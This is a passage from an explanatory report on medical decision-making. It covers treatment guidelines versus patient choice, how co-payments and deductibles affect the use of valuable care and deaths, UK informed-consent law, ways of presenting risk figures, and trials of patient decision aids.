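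All of these calculations leave out the value people put on deciding for themselves. John Stuart Mill, whom Manski and Sheshinski quote, wrote in 1859 that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling them. On Mill's view, the 70% figure would be irrelevant for a competent adult. It is more relevant to guidelines that bind doctors, because a doctor has no right to make errors with someone else's health.

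### What trial results leave open

The 70% figure depends on knowing the risk in each group and how often patients choose wrongly. Guideline writers usually know much less. They may know from a trial that treatment A would succeed for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%. If they impose A, 60% of patients will do well. If they let patients choose, the success rate could be anything from 10% to 100%, as Manski proved in 1997.

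This is because we can't tell from the trial whether A and B work for the same people. A works for 60% of patients and B for 50%, so at least 10% must do well on either. If the overlap is only 10%, A alone works for 50% and B alone works for the other 40%. The success rate would then be 100% if every patient chose correctly and 10% if every patient chose wrongly. At the other extreme, A might help everyone whom B helps, and the success rate would then be between 50% and 60% however patients chose.

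Nobody thinks that patients always choose wrongly, so 10% is a lower limit rather than a forecast. But imposing A gives 60%, which is well inside the range of possible success rates under free choice, so guideline writers can't decide from the trial alone whether to impose it. The range is narrower when both treatments work for nearly everyone. With success rates of 95% and 90%, free choice must give at least 85%.

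### The breast cancer guideline

In an American guideline, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommends routine checks for women whose risk of invasive breast cancer over the next five years is below 1.7%, and more aggressive measures, which could include more frequent mammograms, for women above that threshold. Like the treatment in the running example, more frequent mammograms don't change a woman's risk of cancer but may make the disease less severe by catching a tumour earlier. The threshold formula therefore applies directly. A cut-off of 1.7% implies that the benefit of earlier detection to a woman who gets cancer is about 58 times the harm of extra screening to a woman who doesn't.

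That may be a fair estimate for mammograms, which have mild harms. It is very unlikely to be right for the preventive removal of both breasts, and a woman who hates being recalled after false alarms may disagree with it even for mammograms.

The risk comes from a tool, based on research published in 1989, that uses eight facts about a woman, including her age and how many close relatives have had the disease. It doesn't include how old the relatives were when they fell ill, so a sister who had cancer at 35 counts the same as a mother who had it at 80. It also leaves out heavy drinking and cancer in aunts and grandmothers, and it groups Ashkenazi Jewish women with other white women although they are more likely to carry a dangerous mutation. A doctor can ask about any of these. Officially the guideline is only advice, but insurers may refuse to pay for care that departs from it, and a doctor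 who follows it has a defence against a malpractice claim.

If the tool is wrong for some women, 1.7% may be the wrong cut-off even if the value judgement behind it is right. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study this combination of an imperfect prediction and a conventional cut-off. In the simplest case, a tool that always reported half the true risk would work well for the patient in the example if the doctor used a cut-off of about 4.5% instead of 9.1%. Real tools are wrong in less regular ways. Dominitz and Manski measured the worst loss each combination could cause across all possible patterns of true risk, and found that it could be large. But it was often close to zero if risk never fell as the observed characteristic rose and they chose the cut-off to suit the model. So guideline writers might do better to adjust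 the cut-off to their tool than to take it from the formula.

### Doctors' judgement and statistical prediction

Doctors can use facts that a risk tool leaves out, but there is much evidence that they use them badly. Since the 1940s psychologists have compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed the research in 1989 and found that the formulas did better when both had the same information. Clinicians did not outperform the formulas even when they had extra information, such as an interview with the patient. According to Manski and Sheshinski, later research has mostly confirmed this.

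Manski and Sheshinski think the evidence doesn't show that doctors should simply follow the guideline. The research compares predictions, but a decision also depends on what the patient cares about. Most of the studies also asked for a yes or no, and a doctor who answers "no" has only revealed that they think illness is less likely than not, which is almost useless when the treatment threshold is 9.1%. In the example above, a doctor who predicted that every patient would stay well would be right 93% of the time. No formula with the same information could be right more often, since even the higher-risk patients will probably stay well. But the doctor's answers wouldn't distinguish a 3% risk from a 13% one, and the treatment decision depends on that difference.

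This objection weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. If doctors gain little from extra facts when they predict whether someone will fall ill, it would be surprising if they were good at the harder job of telling 3% from 13%. They would have to sort patients correctly more than 70% of the time to beat the guideline in the example, and nothing in the research on yes-or-no predictions shows that they can.

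Very little of the research on this question is about patients. Patients usually know less than their doctors about the risk and more about how bad the side effects are. So the case for a guideline is stronger when patients differ mainly in risk, which a better tool could measure, than when they differ mainly in values. For blood thinners after a clot, the treatment threshold ranges from 0.3% to 5.9% depending on the patient's values, so a single rule for everyone would ignore most of what matters.

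### What the planner would need to know

Manski and Sheshinski's larger conclusion is that planners are boundedly rational too. To choose the best policy, a planner needs to know what people want and how often they fail to get it, and people's choices don't reveal the two separately. Suppose a patient with a 13% risk refuses treatment. The patient may think the risk is 6%, in which case refusing is a mistake, with a loss of 0.0086. Or the patient may know the risk but mind the side effects a little more than average, at just over 0.03 instead of 0.02, in which case refusing is correct. The planner sees the same choice in both cases, and a policy that corrected the first patient would harm the second.

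Economists who design taxes and pension rules around people's mistakes have been more hopeful. Stefano DellaVigna argued in 2018 that researchers can estimate preferences and biases together by fitting a detailed model of behaviour to data, although he warned that the estimates are only as good as the model's assumptions. Emmanuel Farhi and Xavier Gabaix wrote that the evidence was limited but hoped that more would come. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck called measuring how much people's mistakes harm them one of the central challenges of the field, but still estimated the best default for American pension plans. Manski and Sheshinski call such analysis "incredible certitude" and want researchers to study policy as a choice under uncertainty, using only what researchers can credibly claim to know about people's preferences and mistakes.

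The research on patients gives some support to the pessimists. In the Punjab trial, for example, the estimate of how much patients valued the future depended heavily on the version of the model. But a guideline panel has an easier job than someone designing an income tax. It doesn't need to know exactly how often patients err, only whether they err more or less often than the break-even rate, which was 30% in the example. It can also test for misunderstanding by asking patients what they think their risk is and how much they mind the side effects, though some people who know the figures don't use them.

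If the panel can't find out how well patients choose, it still has to decide. One rule Manski recommends is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest. He hasn't applied it to patients who make mistakes, but it can be used here. Suppose the panel knows the two groups' risks and utilities but is sure only that patients do at least as well as a coin toss. Free choice could then lose as much as 0.0057, while the guideline loses 0.0034, so under this rule the panel should impose the guideline. The same is true whenever there are two options and the panel knows only this much about how well patients choose, because a coin toss can never beat the better single rule.

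Ignorance about the treatment supports the opposite conclusion. If the harm from side effects is 0.01 but the panel has put it at 0.02, the true threshold is 4.8%, and a guideline that recommends watching for everyone in a group with an average risk of 7% is wrong for the average patient. People who have taken the treatment could tell the panel that it has overestimated the harm.

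## What patients should pay: charges that assume rational use of care

Patients may have to pay part of the price of a drug even when a guideline advises them to take it. Insurers charge a fixed sum per prescription or visit (a co-payment), a percentage of the price (coinsurance), or the full price up to a yearly limit before coverage begins (a deductible). American patients spent about $471 billion out of pocket in 2022, according to *Economic Evidence on Cost Sharing and Alternative Insurance Designs* (Graf, Baumgardner and colleagues, 2024). Economists defend these charges mainly by arguing that they lead patients to give up the care worth least to them.

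### The standard argument

Suppose a drug costs an insurer 40 a month and patients get it free. A rational patient takes it if it is worth anything to them, so some people who value it at only 10 take it. Everyone's premiums pay for the difference. Economists call this moral hazard, though it involves no dishonesty. *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013) traces the term in modern health economics to Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1963 that insurance increases the demand for care.

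A charge of 20 puts off the patients who value the drug at less than 20 and nobody else. Each of them was getting less than 20 from something that cost 40, so society gains at least 20 each time one of them stops. A charge of 40 would remove all the waste, but it would also leave sick people with no insurance for the drug. The standard formula for the best compromise is

(c − p) / p = I / η

Here c is the cost of the treatment and p is the charge. I is the proportion by which an extra pound is worth more to people when they need treatment than on average. η (eta) is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the charge rises by 1%. The more readily patients stop treatment when the charge rises, the closer the charge should be to the full cost.

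The formula for waste contains no measure of health. Economists observe how many people stop getting care when its price rises, and infer that the care was worth less to them than the charge. This inference depends on patients knowing what the care does for them. Using this reasoning and data from an American experiment, economists estimated that giving people free care, instead of charging them 95% of the price, wasted $291 per person in 1984 dollars.

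### When patients misjudge the benefit

Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2015), in *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance*, drop this assumption. In their model, a rational patient accepts treatment if its benefit, b, is greater than the charge, p. A real patient accepts it if

b + ε > p

where ε (epsilon) is the patient's error. It is negative for someone who undervalues the treatment and positive for someone who overvalues it. Behavioural hazard is the underuse or overuse that results.

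Suppose the drug that costs 40 treats high blood pressure and is worth 60 a month to a patient who thinks it is worth only 15, an error of −45. The patient takes the drug while it is free and stops when the insurer starts charging 20.

| When the patient stops | Standard analysis | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit the patient loses | Less than 20 | 60 |
| Cost the insurer saves | 40 | 40 |
| Result for the two together | Gain of at least 20 | Loss of 20 |

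An analyst who learned that the patient would stop at exactly 15 would estimate the gain at 25, which is even further from the truth.

Present bias alone could cause an error this large. If the drug brings a later benefit of 71 and an immediate bother of 11, it is worth 60. With the average β in the Punjab trial, 0.365, the patient would value the benefit at 26 on the day, and so the drug at 15. With a β of 0.75, the patient would value the drug at 42 and pay the charge.

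Once the model allows for patients' errors, the number who stop taking a drug no longer shows whether a charge does good. If those who stop are mostly people who undervalue the drug, the charge is worse the more of them stop. The best charge, if we ignore the value of insurance itself, is c + ε. For this drug that is 40 − 45 = −5, so the insurer should pay patients 5 a month to take it. If everyone undervalues the drug by 45, the patients who take it with this payment are exactly those for whom the drug is worth more than 40.

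The same formula can give a charge above the full cost. Suppose antibiotics for a child's earache cost 10 and are worth 2, but parents value them at 25. Parents would buy them even at full price. The best charge is the cost plus the 23 by which parents overvalue them, or 33, so in practice insurance shouldn't cover them.

### Do charges remove the least valuable care?

If patients judged the value of care well, charges would cut useless care much more than useful care. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which produced the $291 estimate, is the best-known test. Between 1974 and 1981, researchers insured more than 5,800 people in about 2,000 American families, assigning each family to a plan at random. The plans ranged from free care to a charge of 95% of the price, and a family paid at most $1,000 a year.

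People who had to pay used less care, and economists usually summarise the result as an elasticity of −0.2, meaning that a 10% rise in price cuts spending by about 2%. Aron-Dine and colleagues caution against relying on one number, because the caps meant the price could fall to zero partway through the year. The kind of care people cut matters more here. Baicker and colleagues, in the 2012 version of their paper, cite an analysis in which charges reduced the use of highly effective care by 21% and of less effective care by 26%. The use of beta blockers, which prevent deaths after a heart attack, fell by 40%, as did the use of cold remedies. Insulin use fell by 44% and the use of hay fever treatment by 6%.

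*Distinguishing moral hazard from access for high-cost healthcare under insurance* reports the RAND experiment's best evidence for charging patients, which is that the typical participant with more generous insurance spent more and was not detectably healthier. But the families were chosen to represent Americans under 62, most of whom had little to lose by missing a few years of treatment. Any harm to the minority with heart disease or diabetes would hardly show in the result for the typical participant.

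Patients sometimes distinguish necessary care from unnecessary care. When one insurer introduced a charge of $25 to $35 for emergency department visits, visits for minor problems fell by 21% and visits for emergencies, such as heart attacks and appendicitis, fell by 9.6%. This is better than an equal fall in both, but the harm from one untreated heart attack could outweigh the savings from avoiding many unnecessary visits.

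*What Does a Deductible Do?* (Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues, 2017) studied a large American firm that moved its employees from free care to a plan with a high deductible. Above the deductible, employees paid 10% of the price until they reached a yearly cap, and nothing after that. The doctors and services covered stayed the same, and the firm paid employees a lump sum about equal to the average new charge. The firm insured more than 105,000 employees and family members. The typical employee earned over $125,000, so nearly all of them could presumably afford a prescription.

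Spending fell by 11.8% to 13.8%. None of the fall came from finding cheaper providers, though the firm gave employees an online tool for comparing prices, and choosing a mid-priced provider instead of an expensive one would have saved about 20%. Employees simply used less care:

| Usually high-value care | Fall in use | Usually low-value care | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes drugs | 48% | Antibiotics for respiratory infections | 44% |
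| Physical therapy | 30% | Head scans for simple headaches | 31% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 24% | Sinus scans for acute sinusitis | 26% |
| Statins (cholesterol drugs) | 20% | Scans for ordinary low back pain | 21% |

The firm moved everyone at once, so there was no randomised comparison group. But employees' use of medical care had been rising by 6% to 8% a year, and it fell by 18% in the year of the change. Two comparisons with other groups gave similar estimates for total spending.

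Many of the employees who cut back would have paid almost nothing extra if they had kept using the same care. Someone with a serious chronic illness will pass the deductible anyway, so filling a prescription in January only brings forward a payment they would make by summer. A rational patient would ignore the January price. But while employees were below the deductible, they spent 42% less than similar people had under free care, even after Brot-Goldberg and colleagues allowed for the price employees could expect at the end of the year. They still hadn't learned to ignore the current price by the second year. The older Americans in Dalton and colleagues' study made a similar mistake about a limit on drug cover.

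So the charge isn't even the price economists intended patients to respond to. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, a review of remedies, still finds the strongest evidence for cost sharing, but the evidence it cites is that cost sharing lowers spending. By that measure, the fall in spending at this firm would count as a success, including the part that came from people stopping half of the diabetes drugs.

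### Charges and deaths

Few studies can show whether such cutbacks kill patients, because those who stop their drugs differ in other ways from those who don't. *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing* (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2024) avoids this problem in a study of Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over.

Medicare's drug plans had the yearly limit of about $2,500 that Dalton and colleagues studied. Patients paid about a quarter of the cost of their drugs until they reached the limit, and then the price jumped. People could join in the month they turned 65, and the limit was the same whichever month they joined. Someone who joined in February could therefore use about $228 of drugs a month without passing the limit, while someone who joined in September could use $628. Birth month is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Chandra and colleagues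 confirmed that their early drug use and death rates were similar.

Of the 358,706 people in the sample, the limit mattered mainly to the 27% whose early spending put them on course to reach it. In this group, 35% of those who joined in February had reached the limit by December, compared with under 1% of those who joined in September. The February joiners collected about 25 fewer days' supply in December than the September joiners, totaled across all their drugs. December deaths rose by 13.9%, or about 1.6 per 10,000 people, for each $100 less in the monthly budget.

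That is a very large effect for a short interruption, and the figures imply that it rests on only about 115 deaths in the whole group that December. To test whether it arose by chance, Chandra and colleagues repeated the analysis on 544 similar populations in which the month of joining or birth made no difference to the drug budget. The real estimate was larger than 97.8% of the estimates from these populations, so chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 45. Other checks make chance less likely. There was no clear effect among people who spent too little to reach the limit, or after 2010, when the government began to reduce the charges above it. The effect on deaths was reversed among the heaviest spenders, for whom joining early is an advantage because a second threshold makes drugs nearly free again.

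Stopping a drug suddenly can also be more dangerous than never starting it. In a small 1975 trial that alternated a beta blocker with a placebo, 10 of the 20 patients had serious heart problems, all during the weeks on placebo. This danger makes the result more believable, but it also means that the deaths are mainly evidence against abrupt jumps in price. A small, steady co-payment might do much less harm. The gap in Medicare's cover closed completely in 2020.

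Chandra and colleagues estimate that preventing these interruptions would cost $11,321 per year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $200,000 that American analysts usually regard as good value.

### Charging less for high-value care

Value-based insurance sets each charge according to how much good the treatment does as well as its cost. A plan might make statins free after a heart attack and charge more for a scan for ordinary back pain. Baicker and colleagues' model supports this approach because it implies that patients should be charged less for treatments they undervalue.

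The 2012 version of their paper reanalyses a trial that tested the idea. Researchers randomly assigned patients leaving hospital after a heart attack to either their usual cover, with co-payments of about $12 to $20, or free statins, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors (which lower blood pressure). Adherence was between 35% and 50% under usual cover. Free drugs raised it by about 5 percentage points and increased spending on heart drugs by $106 per patient. Patients had been paying about 25% of the price, so under the standard analysis the extra drugs were worth at most $26.50 to them, a loss of at least $79.50.

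The trial also found that the share of patients who had another heart attack was 1.1 percentage points lower in the group with free drugs, and the share who died of heart disease or stroke was 0.3 points lower. At $1 million per life saved, the fall in deaths is worth $3,000 per patient, so free drugs bring a net gain of $2,894. That figure could be far too high, because the fall in deaths wasn't statistically significant. But the fall in heart attacks was significant. It alone would cover the $106 if avoiding a heart attack were worth about $9,600, and avoiding one is surely worth more.

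The effect on behaviour was much smaller than the effect on value. Even when the drugs were free, around half of these patients didn't take them properly. Baicker and colleagues note that adherence to diabetes drugs appears to be especially low among patients on Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, who pay nothing for the drugs. Lower charges can't do much for patients who forget their pills or doubt that they work.

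A free service can also become less accessible if patients have to pay for the visit. Preventive care was free before and after the change at the firm Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied, yet use of general preventive services fell by 7.5%. Employees went to the doctor less often, but received slightly more preventive care per visit. Under the Affordable Care Act, American private plans must cover recommended preventive services without charge. Graf and colleagues cite a review in which most studies found that use rose, particularly among poorer patients.

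Graf and colleagues reviewed 31 studies that compared ways of charging patients and concluded that the evidence doesn't support broad charges as a way to make care more efficient. The team included an employee of the drug company Johnson & Johnson and the director of a university centre that promotes value-based insurance, and both would gain from lower charges for drugs. Only six of the studies dealt with behavioural hazard, so the review is stronger evidence that broad charges haven't been shown to be efficient than that value-based charges are efficient.

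Setting the right charge is also difficult because the same treatment can benefit one patient much more than another. Bowel cancer screening is good value for most people in their fifties, but Brot-Goldberg and colleagues class it as low-value for people under 50. An insurer can vary a charge by age or diagnosis, but not by everything that affects the benefit. Insurers may also have little reason to match charges to benefits. Baicker and colleagues cite an estimate that better management of diabetes saves an insurer very little over ten years, although it gives each patient a longer and better life, a gain valued at about $30,000.

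### What patients may know about side effects

Economists who defend charges can reply that the patient knows something the analyst doesn't. Kessler and Zhang set out this view in *Behavioral Economics and Health*, though they don't think it holds for everyone. On this view, if a rational patient stops taking a prescribed drug, the cost and side effects must outweigh the lower risk of a heart attack for that patient, and a doctor can do no better than trust the decision.

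In the blood pressure example, the value of 60 might come from a trial that measured strokes and heart attacks but not tiredness. If tiredness lowers the drug's value to this patient by 45 a month, the drug is worth only 15. The patient is then making no error, and the charge of 20 produces a gain of 25, as in the standard analysis. The charge does harm only if the unmeasured side effects lower the drug's value by less than 20.

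Baicker and colleagues answer that for some drugs the side effects would have to be implausibly bad to cancel the gain. In the heart attack trial, they would have to be as bad as losing $2,894 a year, averaged over everyone offered free drugs. Adherence rose by only about 5 points, so for each additional patient who took the drugs the side effects would have to be roughly 20 times as bad as that. The argument depends on the estimated effect on deaths, which is uncertain, but even a tenth of that effect would leave a gain too large for ordinary side effects to cancel.

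Patients who knew how much a drug helped them would be less likely to stop taking it if they had more to gain. Chandra and colleagues used patients' early medical records to predict who was most likely to have a heart attack or stroke. When the drug budget shrank by $100 a month, high-risk patients cut their heart drugs by 2.46 days' supply in December, and lower-risk patients by 0.60. This is the opposite of what we would expect if patients knew the drugs' benefits. Some of the difference may arise because high-risk patients take more drugs and so have more to cut, and they may also have more side effects. Cutbacks were similar in rich and poor areas, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patients may notice a drug's side effects without knowing what it prevents. In a survey of 65-year-olds, only a third thought that stopping their drugs for up to a month could have serious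 consequences.

When side effects can't be measured, Baicker and colleagues suggest comparing the effect of a reminder with the effect of a price change. Suppose that after patients start getting text messages, the insurer could raise the charge by 10 and still have as many patients taking the drug as before. The messages haven't reduced the side effects, so the patients must have been undervaluing the drug by at least 10. This assumes that the messages only correct a mistake and don't pressure patients into taking a drug they have good reason to avoid.

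The reply is much stronger for treatments whose drawbacks are large and vary between people. Baicker and colleagues give the example of colonoscopy, which some people mind far more than others. Someone who refuses a free one may be making a mistake, but we can't tell from the refusal alone, or from a trial that counted only cancers.

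## Informing patients: consent law, risk formats and decision aids

A lower charge can get patients to take a drug without changing what they think it does for them. A health service can also try to correct mistaken beliefs by giving patients the facts in a form they can use, then leaving the choice to them. This policy keeps the rational patient as its goal and tries to bring real patients closer to it. UK law already requires part of it.

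### What doctors have to disclose

Nadine Montgomery, who had insulin-dependent diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Women with diabetes often have large babies, and she had a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too broad to follow the head out. She had told her obstetrician more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal delivery. The obstetrician did not mention the risk because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was against their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and the lack of oxygen caused severe injuries.

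The Scottish courts had applied the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test for advice about risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A doctor must now take reasonable care to make sure that the patient knows of any material risk in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would.

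The part about the particular patient comes from an Australian case. A woman who was already blind in one eye had not been told that an operation could blind the other, a risk that mattered far more to her than to most people. Because the importance of a risk varies between patients, the judges held that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and how risky the alternatives are. Calculating expected utility would require the same information, but the law doesn't require patients to do the calculation.

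To win damages, a patient must normally show that the information would have changed the decision. The courts disagreed about Montgomery because they considered different risks. The lower courts asked how she would have reacted to the very small risk of a grave injury to the baby, and thought she would have chosen a vaginal birth anyway. The Supreme Court considered the 9% to 10% risk of the emergency, which is dangerous for the mother too, and concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean. The obstetrician herself had testified that any diabetic woman told of that risk would ask for one.

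The judges wanted the law to treat patients, as far as possible, as "adults who are capable of understanding" that treatment is uncertain and may involve risks. They added that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or getting a signature on a form. This standard is hard to meet. Stefanescu Schmidt and colleagues cite a study of pairs of patients and professionals in which 45% of pairs remembered setting different goals at the same consultation, and 21% disagreed about what they had decided.

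Telling patients about every serious risk may also put some of them off treatment that would do them good. In 2008 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, told them to mention a possible serious harm even if it was very unlikely, and people tend to overweight very small risks. The law lets a doctor withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice the doctor thinks is bad. The judges also considered the objections that consultations are too short and that patients would sue more. They replied mainly that respect for patients' dignity requires disclosure. This is an argument about rights, so it holds even if some patients choose worse as a result.

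Doctors still control which options patients hear about. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the professional test applies to whether an alternative treatment is reasonable, and so whether the doctor needs to discuss it (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable*). *Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that this is inconsistent with Montgomery and could undo much of its progress. The objection has some force, since patients can't weigh options they haven't been told about. But someone has to decide which treatments are worth discussing in an eleven-minute consultation, and patients can hardly do that before they know what the treatments are.

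### The right to make an unwise choice

The law in England and Wales protects irrational choices. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, doctors must assume that a patient can decide unless someone establishes otherwise, and they may not treat a patient as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. The government's explanatory notes to the Act state that a person who is able to decide has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions".

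Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. A person who understands an explanation in simple language or with visual aids counts as understanding, so a doctor who has tried only percentages can't yet conclude that the patient doesn't understand. The person lacks capacity only if the inability comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

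A patient who knows a risk but ignores it can still pass the Act's "use or weigh" test, because the test is whether people can weigh information, and most people who neglect a probability probably could use it if they tried. If breaking the rules of expected utility counted as an inability to weigh, more than half of the money managers in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would lack capacity. A patient who rejects the information as false is a harder case, which is why the courts disagreed about Sudiksha Thirumalesh.

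Lady Hale, one of the judges in Montgomery, wrote that a woman may value a natural birth enough to accept the risks to herself and her baby, and that doctors must respect this. She thought the same should apply to a woman who wants a caesarean. Neither woman has to show that her choice follows from her values and the probabilities. The law therefore assumes that patients can understand what their doctors tell them, but not that they will choose well.

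### Describing the benefit of a screening test

Patients' understanding depends a good deal on how the doctor presents the figures. In an illustration with round numbers, 5 in 1,000 women over 50 die of breast cancer within ten years without screening, compared with 4 in 1,000 with screening.

The relative risk reduction is the fall in risk as a share of the original risk, here (5 − 4) / 5 = 20%. The absolute risk reduction is the difference between the two risks, 0.5% − 0.4% = 0.1 percentage points, or one woman in 1,000. Both figures are correct, but a woman who takes "20% fewer deaths" to mean that screening saves 20 women in every 100 overestimates the benefit by a factor of 200.

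The confusion is worse when a leaflet gives the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms. If screening also leads to between 2 and 10 unnecessary breast removals per 1,000 women, the estimate Djulbegovic and Elqayam used, the leaflet could truthfully put "20% fewer deaths" beside "at most 1% have unnecessary surgery". The benefit then looks at least 20 times as large as the harm, although screening leads to 2 to 10 unnecessary removals for each death it prevents.

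A relative figure also can't show who should have a treatment. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, which describes a tool for teaching the difference between relative and absolute risk, points out that a fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%. If a drug with this effect also caused a side effect as bad as the illness in 2% of people, it would do more good than harm in the first group, preventing five illnesses per 100 people and causing two side effects. In the second group it would do more harm than good, because it would prevent only one illness per 100. The relative figure is still useful to a doctor who knows the patient's risk. If screening cuts deaths by 20% at every level of risk, a woman with twice the usual risk benefits twice as much.

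According to the same paper, both laypeople and health professionals find benefits larger and more convincing when they are given in relative terms. Doctors often see them reported that way. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics* cites a review of four leading medical journals in which 68% of papers gave only relative risks in the abstract, and only about half gave absolute risks anywhere. It also cites an experiment in which physicians were more inclined to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs after seeing only the relative benefit. Critics of those drugs wrote the paper, but the arithmetic behind their complaint about relative risks doesn't depend on their view of cholesterol.

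### Describing a positive result

Now suppose one of the women has a positive mammogram and wants to know whether she has cancer. In percentages, the facts might be that 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, that the test is positive for 90% of women with cancer, and that it is positive for 9% of women without it. The chance that she has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 = 9%

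Many people greatly overestimate the share of women testing positive who have cancer, often putting it close to 90%. They confuse it with the share of women with cancer who test positive.

Natural frequencies are counts of people from a single group, such as 1,000 women who go for screening. Ten have cancer, and 9 of those ten test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 9%. The calculation is easier because the counts already reflect how rare the cancer is. With percentages, the reader has to account for that separately, because the 90% applies to the few women with cancer and the 9% to the many without it. Writing "90 out of 100" and "9 out of 100" wouldn't help, because the two groups would still appear to be the same size.

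*How general is the natural frequency effect* notes that many studies have found that laypeople and physicians struggle with this kind of problem when it is stated in probabilities, and that natural frequencies help them. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how to explain the risk of broken bones, concludes that people consistently understand "X out of 100 people like you" more easily than percentages. It also recommends icon arrays, which are pictures of, for example, 100 small figures with the affected ones coloured in. These make it harder to overlook the people who are not affected, and they help even people who are very bad with numbers.

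A third format uses likelihood ratios. In the example the ratio is 0.90 / 0.09 = 10, so a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomised trial in which 329 people saw test results in both this format and natural frequencies. Participants found natural frequencies much easier to understand, but rated the test as more accurate when they saw the likelihood ratios.

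Frequencies can still mislead, as the running totals in the lung cancer figures did, even though they were counts out of 100. A clearer format also corrects only what patients believe about a risk, not how much weight they give a small risk they already understand.

### Trials of decision aids

A patient decision aid, which can be a booklet, video or website, combines these formats with questions about what matters to the patient. At a minimum, it states the decision, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, including doing nothing where possible, and helps patients work out how much each benefit and harm matters to them.

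Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the latest version of a Cochrane review first published in 2003, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could include general information. Henrard (2024), in *Utiliser des outils d'aide à la décision pour les patients*, a commentary for Belgian doctors, gives the average results for each group:

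| | Usual care | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score, out of 100 | 58.6 | 70.3 |
| Had an accurate idea of the risks | 28% | 53% |
| Made an informed choice that matched their values | 30% | 48% |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 26% | 19% |
| Regret about the decision, out of 100 | 15.6 | 14.5 |

Stacey and colleagues have high confidence in the results for knowledge and risk perception, and in the finding that regret did not differ between patients with and without an aid. Patients with an aid were 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.34). The review excluded trials with hypothetical choices, so its patients faced real decisions, unlike most participants in the experiments on risk.

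Under usual care, only 28% of patients had an accurate idea of the risks. In consent law, a court that assumes patients can understand the risks is right, but in practice most patients probably don't. Even with a decision aid, nearly half had the risks wrong.

Decision aids did not lengthen consultations when patients used them beforehand, and added 1.5 minutes when patients used them with the clinician. That is about 14% of an eleven-minute appointment, which a busy doctor would notice. Dawn Stacey, who leads the review, says in Cochrane's *Transforming healthcare* that aids "only work if they are used". NICE includes them in its guidelines, and a Danish programme involves over 25,000 health professionals, but Henrard writes that most of the tools are not available to doctors in Belgium.

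### Do patients choose differently?

If patients mostly overestimate the benefits of treatment, better information should lead some of them to turn it down. According to Henrard, Stacey and colleagues did find that after using a decision aid, fewer patients chose major elective surgery and more chose conservative treatment. More patients went for bowel cancer screening and fewer for prostate cancer screening. On other decisions, the aids had no effect or mixed effects.

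Another meta-analysis, *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023), combined 58 trials with 14,981 adults and found no overall effect on surgery. Patients with an aid were 0.97 times as likely to choose the invasive treatment (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.04). This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to, because the meta-analysis counted a patient's stated preference when a trial didn't record the actual treatment, and more than a third of its trials were about gynaecology and obstetrics. The effect also differed between types of surgery, so the average could hide a fall for one operation. The result still makes a large overall fall in surgery very unlikely.

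It isn't obvious that a good aid should reduce surgery. An aid that always pushed patients towards less treatment would look like persuasion, so the opposite effects on bowel and prostate screening are reassuring. Women seem to change their minds least about mammograms. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a review of reviews, found that aids greatly improved knowledge of cancer risks and the benefits of screening but had no clear effect on whether people were screened (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.13).

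### Why better knowledge may not mean better choices

The best evidence that aids improve choices is the rise from 30% to 48% in choices that were informed and matched the patient's values, but this evidence has two weaknesses. First, Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in it, and Henrard explains that they marked it down because trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Second, thirteen of the trials used a questionnaire that counts a choice as informed only if the patient knows enough and acts in line with their own attitude. A woman who wants screening and goes for it fails this test if she does badly on the knowledge questions, and passes if an aid has taught her the answers, even though she makes the same choice. Part of the rise must therefore reflect the gain in knowledge counted a second time, and the published averages don't show how large a part.

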